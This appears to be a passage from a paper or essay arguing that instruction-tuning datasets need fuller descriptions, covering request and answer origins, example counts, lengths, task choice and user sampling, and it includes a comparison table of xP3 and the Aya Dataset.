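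The single label "instruction-tuned" can hide important differences between models. Zeng and Huang apply it to InstructGPT, FLAN and Alpaca together and say such models are "often referred to as 'chat models'", though nobody trained FLAN to chat. They also cite the same reference for Alpaca and for training on real users' conversations, but a model generated Alpaca's requests. In their experiments, a small Llama base model that they instruction-tuned themselves never developed meaningful statistical reasoning in later training, whereas Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model was a good starting point.

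Still, a second term would not have explained that difference either. Developers can report answer length, coverage and the list of tasks directly, and a label based on origin conveys them only approximately. This favours using one broad term and describing the data more fully.

### What a dataset description would have to state

A description would have to give the origin of the request and the origin of the answer separately. GPT4-Alpaca and Alpaca differ only in their answers, and that difference nearly tripled the win rate. The description should also include any later editing, translation or rephrasing, because otherwise a lightly corrected template can be mistaken for a request that a person wrote.

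It would also have to count instructions and examples separately. FLAN's size can correctly be given as 620 templates or as more than a million examples, but these figures measure different things. The number of examples per instruction also indicates how easily a model could learn to treat the instruction as a tag.

The lengths of requests and answers matter for training as well as for style. Shi compared ordinary instruction tuning with a method that also computes the loss on the instruction. The second method helped most on datasets with long instructions and short outputs, and it helped more when there were few examples. Neither property depends on who wrote the text, so a developer who knew the lengths could decide whether to try the method without knowing whether the data were recast.

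A description of the data needs to identify which users the requests came from and how the developer selected them if it is to support a claim about users. "Real user prompts" is too vague, because OpenAI's early Playground users and the customers of a finished product may ask for different things. For a claim about new tasks, the description needs to list the source datasets by task.

The table shows what such a description might look like for xP3 and the Aya Dataset.

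| Item | xP3 | Aya Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of requests | People wrote templates, mostly in English, and a program filled them in | Contributors wrote about 89% of pairs and edited recast or translated records for the rest |
| Origin of answers | Labels and texts from existing datasets | Contributors, as above |
| Number of examples | 81 million | 204,114 |
| Length of answers | Mostly one sentence or less, apart from code | 501 characters on average |
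| Choice of tasks | Public datasets for 16 kinds of task | Contributors' own choice, with encouragement to reflect their language and region |
| Users sampled | None | None, as contributors wrote for the project |

With these entries, a reader can apply the definitions by form, origin and distribution without relying on the label. To apply the definition by effect, a reader also needs to know which instruction data the "base model" had already seen, and the model's description should include this. Otherwise, a reader of Ji and colleagues' results could attribute abilities that came from xP3mt to the 200,000 generated examples.
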